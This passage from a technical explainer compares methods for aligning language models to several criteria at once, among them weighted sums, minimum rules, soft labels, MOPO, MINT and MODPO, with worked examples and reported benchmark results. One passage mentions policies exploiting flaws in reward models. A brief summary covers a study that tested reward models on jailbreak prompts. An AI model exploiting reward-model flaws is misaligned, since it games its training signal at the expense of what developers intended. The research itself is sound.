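**Reward distillation** is the most direct approach. Fisch and colleagues fit the difference in implicit rewards to the difference in scores by minimising squared error. They prove that the policy that minimises this error also maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty, for any β. The proof assumes that the scores are finite and fixed, the reference policy gives every possible answer some probability, the training pairs cover all combinations of answers, and the policy can represent any distribution. It also assumes that the true reward is known, which is usually unrealistic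 but holds here because the composite score is the reward by definition. The proof doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model or labels of any kind.

A real pipeline does not meet the coverage condition. Distillation trained only on A and D would make A 22 times as likely as D, but a policy can satisfy that ratio whether it gives A 0.1 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. A finite target therefore removes the pressure to drive D's probability to zero, but does not by itself keep A's probability from falling.

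Fisch and colleagues note that REBEL, a 2024 algorithm from Gao and colleagues, uses the same regression on fresh answers sampled during training.

**Soft labels** also reach the same target. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the label "A wins" with a probability, σ(γm), where γ is the inverse of the label temperature. With γ = 1, A gets 57.7 per cent of the credit in its pair with D and D gets the rest, the same split that sampled labels give on average.

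NVIDIA's reward-aware loss for Nemotron-4 has the same gradient as the soft-label loss. It minimises the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with probabilities σ(βh) and σ(ηm), where η plays the part of γ. This divergence equals the soft-label loss minus a term that doesn't involve the policy. Under the same ideal conditions as distillation, both losses reach the intended objective with a KL coefficient of β/γ, or β/η for NVIDIA's loss. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, so the β in their loss is not the effective strength of their KL penalty.

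Distillation and soft labels differ when the policy cannot fit every pair. If the target gap is 10 and the policy's gap is 8, distillation's squared error is sizeable, but the soft-label loss barely changes because σ(8) and σ(10) are both above 99.9 per cent. The scale of the scores therefore affects how close soft labels are to hard ones. At γ = 1, no label can exceed 73 per cent on the apple-tree scale of 0 to 1, while a five-point lead on a scale of 1 to 10 gives a label of 99.3 per cent.

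*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an **offset** Δ, which grows with the margin, from βh inside the DPO loss. The stated aim is for the chosen answer's implicit reward to exceed the rejected answer's by at least Δ. But the loss keeps falling beyond that point, so with hard labels there is no finite target, as in plain DPO.

The offset Δ changes how much each pair counts during training. In most of their experiments, Δ is the logarithm of the margin, which is negative for margins below 1. At the start of training, this gives a pair with margin m a weight of m/(1 + m), whereas DPO would give every pair a weight of one half. The weight is 0.24 for A over D and 0.04 for B over C. The offset thus acts as a smooth margin filter, reducing the influence of close pairs instead of dropping them.

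### What the experiments found

Distillation helps most clearly when the training pairs are biased. Fisch and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model as the "oracle" that defined true quality. They built training sets in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas the oracle scored it higher in 61 per cent of the original pairs. Distillation used scores from a second reward model, trained on the same biased pairs as DPO. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO on the oracle's scores. Distilling from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on pairs with a different length bias, generally worked best in those cases.

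The advantage almost disappeared on ordinary dialogue data. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the distilled model with the DPO model, it preferred each in 48.2 per cent of comparisons. It preferred the ensemble to the DPO model in 49.7 per cent of comparisons and the DPO model in 46.9 per cent.

For soft labels, Kim and colleagues report scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10:

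| Model and training data (2024) | Before | DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, *UltraFeedback* | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, *UltraFeedback* | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On *UltraFeedback*, the differences between hard and soft labels are too small to support a strong conclusion. When the team removed only the tied pairs, 6 per cent of the data, DPO's score for the 7B model fell from 7.40 to 6.93, a bigger change than any gain from soft labels on that dataset. The Reddit result is more convincing. Vote counts are a noisy guide to quality, and hard labels made the 7B model worse than before training, while soft labels improved it.

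Three other results fit the theory. Smoothing every label by the same amount lowered the 7B model's *UltraFeedback* score to 7.12, so the benefit of soft labels does not come simply from avoiding certainty. IPO, which also sets one target for all pairs, scored 6.50, below the untrained model. In a third pass over the data, DPO's implicit-reward gaps grew sharply and its MT-Bench score dropped, as expected of a loss with no minimum. With soft labels, the gaps stayed moderate and the score rose.

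NVIDIA reported larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. Nemotron-4 340B scored 61.7 on the instruction-following test IFEval after DPO, 78.2 after one round of reward-aware training and 79.9 after two more. Over the same three rounds, its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 88.5 to 92.3. The team's explanation is that DPO had been "unlearning" rejected answers that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. But the new stage also used 300,000 examples instead of 160,000, filtered them less strictly and gave less weight to imitation, so the new loss may account for only part of the gains.

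The offset helped most when data were scarce. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell trained GPT-Neo-2.7B to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the two were much closer. This pattern is consistent with a method that changes how training proceeds but not the model it converges to. In a summarisation test with GPT-J-6B, GPT-4 preferred the offset model to the DPO model in 48 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. With 100 test prompts, only the 62 per cent result is clearly above chance.

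Training on the distances between scores only makes sense if those distances are meaningful. If a judge bunches its grades near the top of the scale, distillation and soft labels train the policy on the bunched distances, while hard labels are unaffected as long as the composite order stays the same. Amini and colleagues count this insensitivity to scale among the attractions of the best-of-n approach. A developer who trusts the scores, however, gets finer control from the weights by training on the distances. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.6 to 0.75 leaves the hard label for A over D unchanged but widens the margin from 0.31 to 0.36, so a policy trained by distillation would favour A over D more strongly.

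## Which compromises can a weighted sum select?

B is the only apple-tree answer that does reasonably well on both criteria, with 0.60 each for helpfulness and accuracy. A developer who wants a balanced answer would probably choose it, but no weighted sum ranks it first.

With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on accuracy, A scores 0.30 + 0.65w and C scores 0.95 − 0.65w. These always add up to 1.25, so the higher of the two is at least 0.625. B scores 0.60 whatever the weights, so it never ranks first. Ranking the responses by the minimum or the product of their two scores would put B first.

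| Answer | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Equal-weight average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If B improved to 0.63 on both criteria, a weighted sum could select it, but only for values of w between 0.492 and 0.508.

### The outer edge of the pool

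Each answer can be plotted as a point on a chart, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. As the line moves towards higher scores, the last point it touches is the top answer. That point always lies on the boundary a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points.

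B lies just inside the band. The straight line from A to C passes through (0.60, 0.65), and B is 0.05 below it in accuracy. B is still Pareto-optimal among the four.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example about mining two minerals. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If its yields are low enough, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable site, so only a nonlinear rule can represent the owner's preference.

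A fixed weighted sum fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts when it is used to pick single answers from a pool, as a developer does when building pairs. This limit mostly doesn't apply to a policy, because a policy can vary its answers. Papers on alignment often treat the limit as a general defect. For example, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that a fixed weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts".

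### Policies that randomise

A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time averages 0.625 on both helpfulness and accuracy. Both averages are higher than those of a policy that always answers B, although A and C each score much higher on one criterion than on the other. So always answering B is not Pareto-optimal among policies, even though B is Pareto-optimal among single answers.

Mixing any two policies gives a third whose average scores lie on the straight line between theirs. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set, whose outer edge has no dents. For every point on its Pareto front, there are weights under which no policy has a higher weighted sum.

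*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, which Lu and colleagues cite for their claim, also makes this distinction. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the best policy under a nonlinear rule may be one that no weighted sum selects, but if randomising is allowed, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select are enough. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise notes that weighted sums cover the whole Pareto front only for a class of stochastic policies. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the convexity result to defend weighted sums.

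Without a KL penalty, every mixture of A and C has the same weighted sum at w = 0.5, so the even mixture is only one of many best policies. At any other weight, the best policy always gives A or always gives C. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with a KL penalty, each set of weights has exactly one best policy, and every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some weights. This result counts the penalty as part of each objective and assumes that the policy can represent any distribution.

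If the four apple-tree answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the weights are equal and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 35 per cent of the time, C 35 per cent, B 27 per cent and D 2 per cent. It averages 0.615 on helpfulness and 0.609 on accuracy, while B scores 0.60 on both.

The relation between a network's parameters and its average scores is non-convex, as Lu and colleagues also argue, and this can make the best policy hard to find. If a network can't represent some mixtures, the set of average scores it can attain may also be non-convex. But their experiments don't show that this caused the problems they observed. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and compared fixed weights with a method that boosts the reward whenever a new checkpoint extends the Pareto front. The method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 when the weights favoured accuracy but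 lowered it from 0.832 to 0.825 when they were equal. They tried only three sets of fixed weights, too few to show that no weights would have worked. Their other explanation, that easy objectives stop improving early but still receive the same share of the training effort, fits the gains at least as well.

### Per answer or on average?

With a nonlinear rule f, such as the minimum, a developer has to decide when to apply it. Two objectives are possible:

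E[ f(r₁, r₂) ], the average of the rule over single answers

f( E[r₁], E[r₂] ), the rule applied to the average scores

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call these *expected scalarised returns* and *scalarised expected returns*. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that the two are equal when f is linear, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. When f is not linear, the best policy can depend on which of the two is used. For example, when f is the minimum, they rank two apple-tree policies in opposite orders.

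| Policy | Average of the minimum | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A or C, half the time each | 0.30 | 0.625 |

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the choice with medical treatment. A patient weighing a cure against side effects cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients, so the rule should apply to each outcome separately. Someone asking how to prune a tree is in much the same position, because an accurate answer given to another user doesn't help them.

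The developer computes the composite score for one answer at a time, and each label compares two single answers, so no label can record a preference for a mixture of A and C over B. With sampled labels and the other ideal conditions, DPO maximises the expected composite score of single answers minus the KL penalty, whether the composite is a sum or a minimum. Hard labels discard how far apart the composite scores are, but they still rank single answers.

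The result changes a lot if the composite is the minimum of the two scores. The best policy at β = 0.1 then gives B 89 per cent of the time, A and C 4 per cent each, and D 2 per cent. Its average scores are both about 0.60, slightly lower than those of the equal-weight policy. But the weaker of an answer's two scores averages 0.57, compared with 0.38 under equal weights, where most users get a lopsided answer.

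A developer who does want the rule applied to averages needs another method. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough to optimise a strictly increasing rule of this kind. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm for objectives that depend on the whole policy, such as a smooth version of the minimum, and proves that the algorithm converges for objectives that are concave in the policy's probabilities.

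### From the average to the minimum

Power means form a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum and beyond the average in the other direction. For two scores a and b,

M_p(a, b) = ( (aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2 )^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on the other. At p = 1 the high score offsets the low one fully, and as p falls the lower score counts for more.

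| p | Name | A and C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | quadratic mean | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 1 | average | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| → 0 | geometric mean, √(ab) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| → −∞ | minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

B comes first for any p below about 0.72, so a rule less extreme than the minimum can select it. The geometric mean ranks answers in the same order as the product and can also take weights. With the developer's original weights, helpfulness^0.6 × accuracy^0.4 is 0.600 for B and 0.599 for A, which is practically a tie.

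The minimum can also be weighted if each score is measured as a shortfall from an ideal. *Tchebycheff scalarisation* multiplies each criterion's shortfall by a weight and judges an answer by the largest result, where smaller is better. With an ideal of 1 and equal weights, this ranks answers as the minimum does. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* reports a proof that, for every Pareto-optimal option, including those no weighted sum can select, some set of weights selects it under this rule.

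But the bottom of the ranking also matters for building pairs. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.24 for B, 0.28 for A, 0.32 for D and 0.42 for C. Pairing the highest-ranked answer with the lowest would make B the chosen answer and C, the only fully correct one, the rejected.

All these rules assume that the criteria use comparable scales. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example compresses accuracy to between 0.8 and 0.9. Helpfulness is then the lower score for every answer except A, and ranking by the minimum puts A first and C last. Normalising the scores can make them comparable again, but it usually produces negative scores, for which the product makes no sense.

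### MINT

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, August 2026) tested the minimum of two scores as a rule for building training pairs in emotional-support and price-haggling dialogues. A frozen Llama-3.1-8B judge gave each reply one score for progress on the task and another for how it treated the other person. Each score was a weighted average of three narrower criteria, so the rule took the minimum of two weighted sums.

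For each task, the team took 300 conversations and sampled eight candidate replies at every turn. They added short instructions to some prompts, such as to focus on the task or on rapport, to make the candidates differ, and removed those instructions before training. The chosen reply had the highest minimum score, and the rejected reply had the lowest. Many candidates had the same minimum, so the team broke ties by the sum. They dropped turns where the two minimums differed by less than 0.25 and trained with the standard DPO loss at β = 0.1.

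The emotional-support policy started as a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was then trained on 1,956 pairs. The team tested it on 406 turns from 30 unseen conversations, where each model continued the same human-written dialogue. The average task score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the average emotional score from 0.47 to 0.71. The weaker of the two scores on each turn rose from an average of 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between them shrank from 0.26 to 0.16.

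For negotiation, the team trained Gemma-3-27B-Instruct on 725 pairs without first doing supervised fine-tuning. On 103 test turns, the weaker score rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

The gains were less consistent when the models held whole conversations with a simulated partner. In emotional support, the trained model's advantage over the fine-tuned starting model was 0.235 on the opening turn and 0.145 averaged over ten turns. But the original Llama model, without fine-tuning, caught up with the trained model by about the fifth turn and averaged 0.315 on the weaker score, against the trained model's 0.292. In negotiation, an advantage of 0.077 on the opening turn fell to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that choosing by the minimum score helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is, and only while it stays unbalanced.

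They also argue that weighted sums cause models to sacrifice the harder objective and that using the minimum prevents this. Their experiments don't test that argument, because they compared the trained models only with the original model, the fine-tuned model and human replies, not with a model trained on pairs chosen by a weighted sum. Both scores rose substantially, so their sum did too, and training on the sum might also have raised the weaker score. The comparison would have taken little extra work, because the team had stored every candidate's scores and could have rebuilt the pairs under another rule without using the judge again.

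The same judge, using the same rubrics, selected the training pairs and graded the results. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the judge's preferences more than better support or bargaining. The finding that the emotional-support model surpassed human supporters rests only on this judge's scores.

Pairing the reply that has the highest minimum score with the one that has the lowest also teaches balance less directly than it seems. The rejected reply is the one with the lowest single score. Tu and colleagues describe it as the most lopsided, but it may be poor on every criterion. In the apple-tree pool, the rejected reply would be D, so the pair would not compare B with the lopsided answers A and C. Pairing B with every other answer would include those comparisons.

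### Transforming scores before adding them

Another way to penalise a low score is to bend each criterion's scale before adding. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

u = log σ( r₁ − c₁ ) + log σ( r₂ − c₂ )

where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of two reward models and c₁ and c₂ are the rewards of a reference answer that counts as good enough. Far below the reference, the function is nearly a straight line, so each extra point of reward still counts almost in full. Above the reference it flattens out, and further gains add little.

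The formula comes from defining success as beating the reference on both criteria. If the reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r₁ − c₁) is the probability that the answer beats the reference on the first criterion. Adding the logs of two probabilities gives the log of their product, so u is the log of the probability of success if the two judgments are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed.

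Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers. One beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each criterion, and the other does so 45 per cent of the time on one criterion and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the chance of beating the reference on both criteria is 81 per cent for the balanced answer and about 45 per cent for the other. If the reference policy gave both answers equal probability, the transformed rewards with a KL coefficient of 1 would make the balanced answer 1.8 times as likely as the other.

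Unlike MINT, this experiment included weighted sums. The team used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, and also tried picking the best of up to 191 samples. For the weighted-sum baseline, they tested nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best. An answer succeeded if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria.

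The transformed sum did better with both methods. When the policy stayed close to the reference, the gap was probably due mainly to the stricter treatment of low scores. When the policy moved further away, it exploited flaws in the reward models, so the baseline's success rate fell and the gap grew. The success measure required good results on both criteria. The experiment therefore shows that the transformation achieves what it was designed for, but not that every developer should want it.

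Such a transformation can change which answer wins, and therefore the training pairs, if it is applied to each criterion before adding. Applying it to the composite score would leave hard labels unchanged. Wang and colleagues did not train on pairs, but they suggest that methods that do should rank answers by the sum of the transformed scores, and their best-of-many results support the idea.

The scale of the scores also matters. If both reference scores are 0.5, the apple-tree scores are so close to them that the function is almost straight over that range. The product of the two probabilities is then only slightly higher for B, at 0.2756, than for A and C, at 0.2749. Multiplying all scores and references by ten widens the gap to 0.53 against 0.12.

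A related proposal, *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), applies the economic idea that an extra unit of something is worth less when there is already plenty of it. It identifies two faults in plain sums. Several slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, and improving an already good score counts as much as improving a bad one.

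### A main criterion with floors under the rest

Developers may find it easier to state a minimum standard than a weight. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, build a method on this idea, called MOPO, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. It maximises performance on a main criterion, less a KL penalty, subject to a floor b on every secondary criterion:

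maximise E[ p(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ), subject to E[ q(y) ] ≥ b

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the answer beats a comparison policy's answer on the main and the secondary criterion. The floor applies to an average, so single answers can fall below it. Suppose the apple-tree developer ignores the KL penalty, uses the scores in place of these probabilities, and asks for the most helpful policy with an average accuracy of at least 0.60. The best policy gives A 54 per cent of the time and C 46 per cent, with an average helpfulness of 0.65. If every answer had to reach 0.60 for accuracy, only B and C would qualify, and B would win because it is more helpful. Yu and colleagues use a per-answer floor like this for their image questions, where a chosen answer must earn full credit on its essential items.

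The solution to MOPO's problem turns out to be a weighted sum:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( ( p(y) + λ q(y) ) / β )

The multiplier λ acts as the weight on the secondary criterion. It rises while the policy is below the floor and falls when the policy is above it. A weighted sum can therefore reach any policy that a floor on averages can, but the floor saves the developer from guessing the weight. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes a constrained method as "algebraically identical to linear scalarization with dynamically tuned weights".

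Agnihotri and colleagues motivate their method with two toy problems in which DPO on weighted-sum labels misses large parts of the Pareto front. Prompts and answers are both numbers between 0 and 1. In the first problem, both rewards are concave functions of the answer, so each Pareto-optimal answer to a given prompt maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weight. Any failure must therefore come from using too few weights or from imperfect training. In the second problem, both rewards are convex, so a weighted sum always selects 0 or 1. As in the apple-tree example, a mixture of the two extremes beats every intermediate answer on both average rewards.

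In practice, MOPO differs from its formula. The right floors are usually unknown, so the algorithm periodically resets them to a fraction of what the policy has recently achieved. It also replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and trains by weighted imitation instead of the DPO loss.

The team tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters on two-criterion tasks, and Zephyr-7B-β on three criteria at once. The table shows Zephyr-7B-β's average normalised rewards. PARM guides generation with a reward model that takes the criterion weights as input. MODPO, from *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, is the weighted-sum version of DPO.

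| Method (Zephyr-7B-β) | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beats MODPO, the weighted-sum method, on all three criteria and beats PARM on two. But MOPO's optimum also maximises a weighted sum, so its lead over MODPO can't come from a wider choice of trade-offs. MOPO's moving reference policy and automatic weights are more likely reasons, though the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

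In another test, the team constrained answer length, and the mean length fell within the required range each time. A floor on averages guarantees only the mean, so individual answers could still fall outside the range.

### Even weights, uneven results

A weighted sum can reach every trade-off in average scores, but a developer still has to find the right weights. The obvious approach is to try evenly spaced ones. These are the average scores of the best apple-tree policies at β = 0.1:

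| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 increases average helpfulness by only 0.05, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increases it by 0.26. Near either end of the weight's range, one answer has most of the probability, so a small change in weight has little effect. Near the middle, A and C both have substantial probability, and a small change shifts a lot of it from one to the other.

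Jiang and colleagues derive the exact speed. With one prompt and two criteria, the policy moves along the Pareto front at a rate of

(1/β) · √( w² + (1 − w)² ) · Var( r₁ − r₂ )

where Var is the variance, over the policy's own answers, of the difference between an answer's two scores. The speed is therefore highest when the policy is torn between answers with opposite strengths. It would be zero if every answer scored equally on both criteria, because the weights would then make no difference. Distances here are measured in average scores less the KL penalty.

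SURF trains policies at a few weights, measures how far apart the results are, picks new weights that should space them evenly, and repeats. Its developers tested it in May 2026 on summarising Reddit posts, training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with PPO and one reward model each for quality and faithfulness. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 5.89 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.93, but the ratio's standard deviation across evaluation batches was 5.35, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

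Which weights to emphasise in training also depends on the criteria. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained single models that take the desired weights as part of the prompt. Training mostly on near-equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it produced only a narrow range of trade-offs, and training on weights near the extremes worked better.

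With hard labels, changing the weights changes the training pairs only when two answers swap places in the ranking, so a model trained on those pairs responds to the weights in steps. Over thousands of prompts the steps combine into a smoother response, but equal changes in the weights can still have unequal effects.

### The case for weighted sums

Weighted sums remain the usual choice. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists alternatives such as constraints, Tchebycheff rules and weights that change, but several of these are still weighted sums whose weights are chosen automatically.

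One reason to keep weighted sums is that a policy that maximises one is Pareto-optimal if all the weights are above zero, as Lee and colleagues note. If another policy did better on one criterion and no worse on the others, its weighted sum would be higher. Maximising the plain minimum doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. An answer with 0.60 on both criteria has the same minimum as one with 0.90 and 0.60, which is why MINT needs a tie-break.

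Weighted sums also work better than minimums with a noisy judge. Suppose each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected weighted sum of any answer is unchanged, but B's expected minimum falls from 0.60 to about 0.54, because the minimum takes whichever of its two equal scores has the lower error. A's expected minimum stays at 0.30 because its two scores are too far apart for noise to change which is lower. Using the minimum therefore penalises the balanced answers it is meant to favour, and the penalty grows with the number of criteria, reaching about 0.14 for eight equal scores.

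Sometimes full compensation is also what the developer wants. In the mining example, minerals have prices, so more of one makes up for less of another. Similarly, a slightly less polished answer may be worth accepting if it is more complete. But when a single failure makes an answer useless or dangerous, as with a wrong drug dose, averaging cannot protect the user, and a minimum score for each answer works better than any set of weights.

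## What happens when each criterion labels its own pairs?

A developer can label one set of pairs by helpfulness and another by accuracy, then apply the weights during training instead of combining the scores before labelling. This is the only option for some datasets, because people compared the answers on one quality at a time and nobody recorded scores. The simplest way to use such data is to compute a DPO loss for each criterion's labels and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. This leads to a different policy from weighting the scores, although the two methods look equivalent.

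### Averaging scores and averaging labels

Suppose that one answer leads another by d₁ on the first criterion, d₂ on the second and so on, with a negative number where it trails, and that the weights add up to 1. If the developer averages the scores and then samples labels, the first answer wins with probability

σ( w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … )

If each criterion supplies its own sampled labels, the first answer wins with probability σ(d₁) on the first criterion, σ(d₂) on the second, and so on. Write p for the weighted average of these probabilities and βh, as before, for the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The weighted sum of the DPO losses is then

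−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

As with ordinary DPO on sampled labels, the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = p. For a single pair, the policy therefore fits the average of the criteria's win probabilities, although the intended objective is to fit the win probability of the average score.

Take three equally weighted criteria on which the first answer's leads are +4, −1 and −1. Its average lead is +0.67.

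| Labelling method | Labels favouring the first answer | Best implicit-reward gap | Effect on the first answer's odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then sample labels | 66.1% | +0.67 | about 790 times higher |
| Sample labels on each criterion | 50.7% | +0.03 | 1.3 times higher |
| Hard labels on each criterion | 33.3% | −0.69 | about 1,000 times lower |

The first two rows differ because the logistic function flattens out. A lead of 4 raises the win probability from 50 to 98 per cent, while each deficit of 1 lowers it to 27 per cent. Two small deficits therefore almost cancel one large lead. Even a lead of 100 on the first criterion would raise the average to only 51 per cent. With hard labels, a lead of 4 counts no more than a lead of 1, and the first answer loses by two labels to one.

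Averaging the sampled labels comes much closer to averaging the scores when score differences are small, because the logistic function is nearly straight around zero. In the apple-tree example, answer A leads C by 0.65 on helpfulness and trails it by 0.65 on accuracy. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, averaging the scores gives a gap of 0.13, and averaging the sampled labels gives 0.126. If the judge scored from 0 to 10 instead, the score differences would be ten times larger, and the two gaps would be 1.3 and 0.40. Hard labels on each criterion give 0.41 on either scale.

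The target of 0.41 is finite because 40 per cent of the label weight favours C, whereas hard labels based on the composite score give no finite target. When the criteria agree, as they do on A over D, the pair alone still has no finite target.

### The Borda count

When pairs share answers, the policy has to fit all of them at once. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study how "hidden context" affects reward models. Hidden context is anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the criterion a labeller used. They prove that if all pairs of answers are equally common, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the pooled labels ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another answer. DPO minimises the same kind of loss, so its implicit rewards follow the same order under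 the same conditions.

With hard labels on each criterion, an answer's Borda count is the weighted average of its percentiles on the criteria. Suppose the apple-tree developer swaps the weights, to 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for accuracy, and uses all six pairs. The two policy columns show the best policy at β = 0.1 for the composite score and for the separate labels.

| Answer | Composite score | Intended policy | Borda count | Policy from separate labels |
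|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.575 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.625 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.575 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.225 | under 0.001 |

B is now by far the most likely answer, even though no weighted sum ranks it first. It leads only because the pool includes D, a poor answer, but a developer who wanted balance might welcome the result. A and B each beat D on both criteria, while C beats it only on accuracy. Without D, C would come first, winning 60 per cent of its comparisons by weight, against 50 per cent for B and 40 per cent for A.

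Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and the average score give the same ranking if the criteria add the same kind of independent noise to every answer's average. Trade-offs break that condition. A scores above its average on helpfulness and below it on accuracy, while C does the opposite.

They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The three-criterion example shows why, since cutting the first answer's lead on one criterion from 4 to 1.5 would turn its average lead of 0.67 into a deficit of 0.17 without changing any hard label.

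This insensitivity also has an advantage. The lenient judge compressed the accuracy scores, but separate accuracy labels would have stayed the same, and accuracy would have kept its full share of the label weight.

To see the effect of pooling on real data, the team trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the labels reflect helpfulness and half harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both.

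Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range when the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the figure to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary pooled model. This approach suits data in which nobody recorded the criterion behind each label. A developer who knows the criterion can optimise the weighted sum directly.

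### MODPO: labels from one criterion, scores from the rest

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, is the method mentioned earlier that needs labels for only one criterion. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from the formula for the best policy under a weighted sum. Write g(y) for log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]. At the optimum,

w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … = β g(y) + β log Z(x)

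Suppose the labels come from criterion k and follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward rₖ. Solving the equation for rₖ gives

rₖ(y) = ( β g(y) + β log Z(x) − Σ wⱼrⱼ(y) ) / wₖ

where the sum covers every criterion except k. The labels depend only on the difference in rₖ between two answers, so the term with Z(x) cancels, as it does in ordinary DPO. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( [ β g(y⁺) − β g(y⁻) − Σ wⱼ( rⱼ(y⁺) − rⱼ(y⁻) ) ] / wₖ )

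The paper calls the subtracted part a margin, although it covers only the other criteria. Its values come from reward models, so the developer has to train these first or find suitable public ones.

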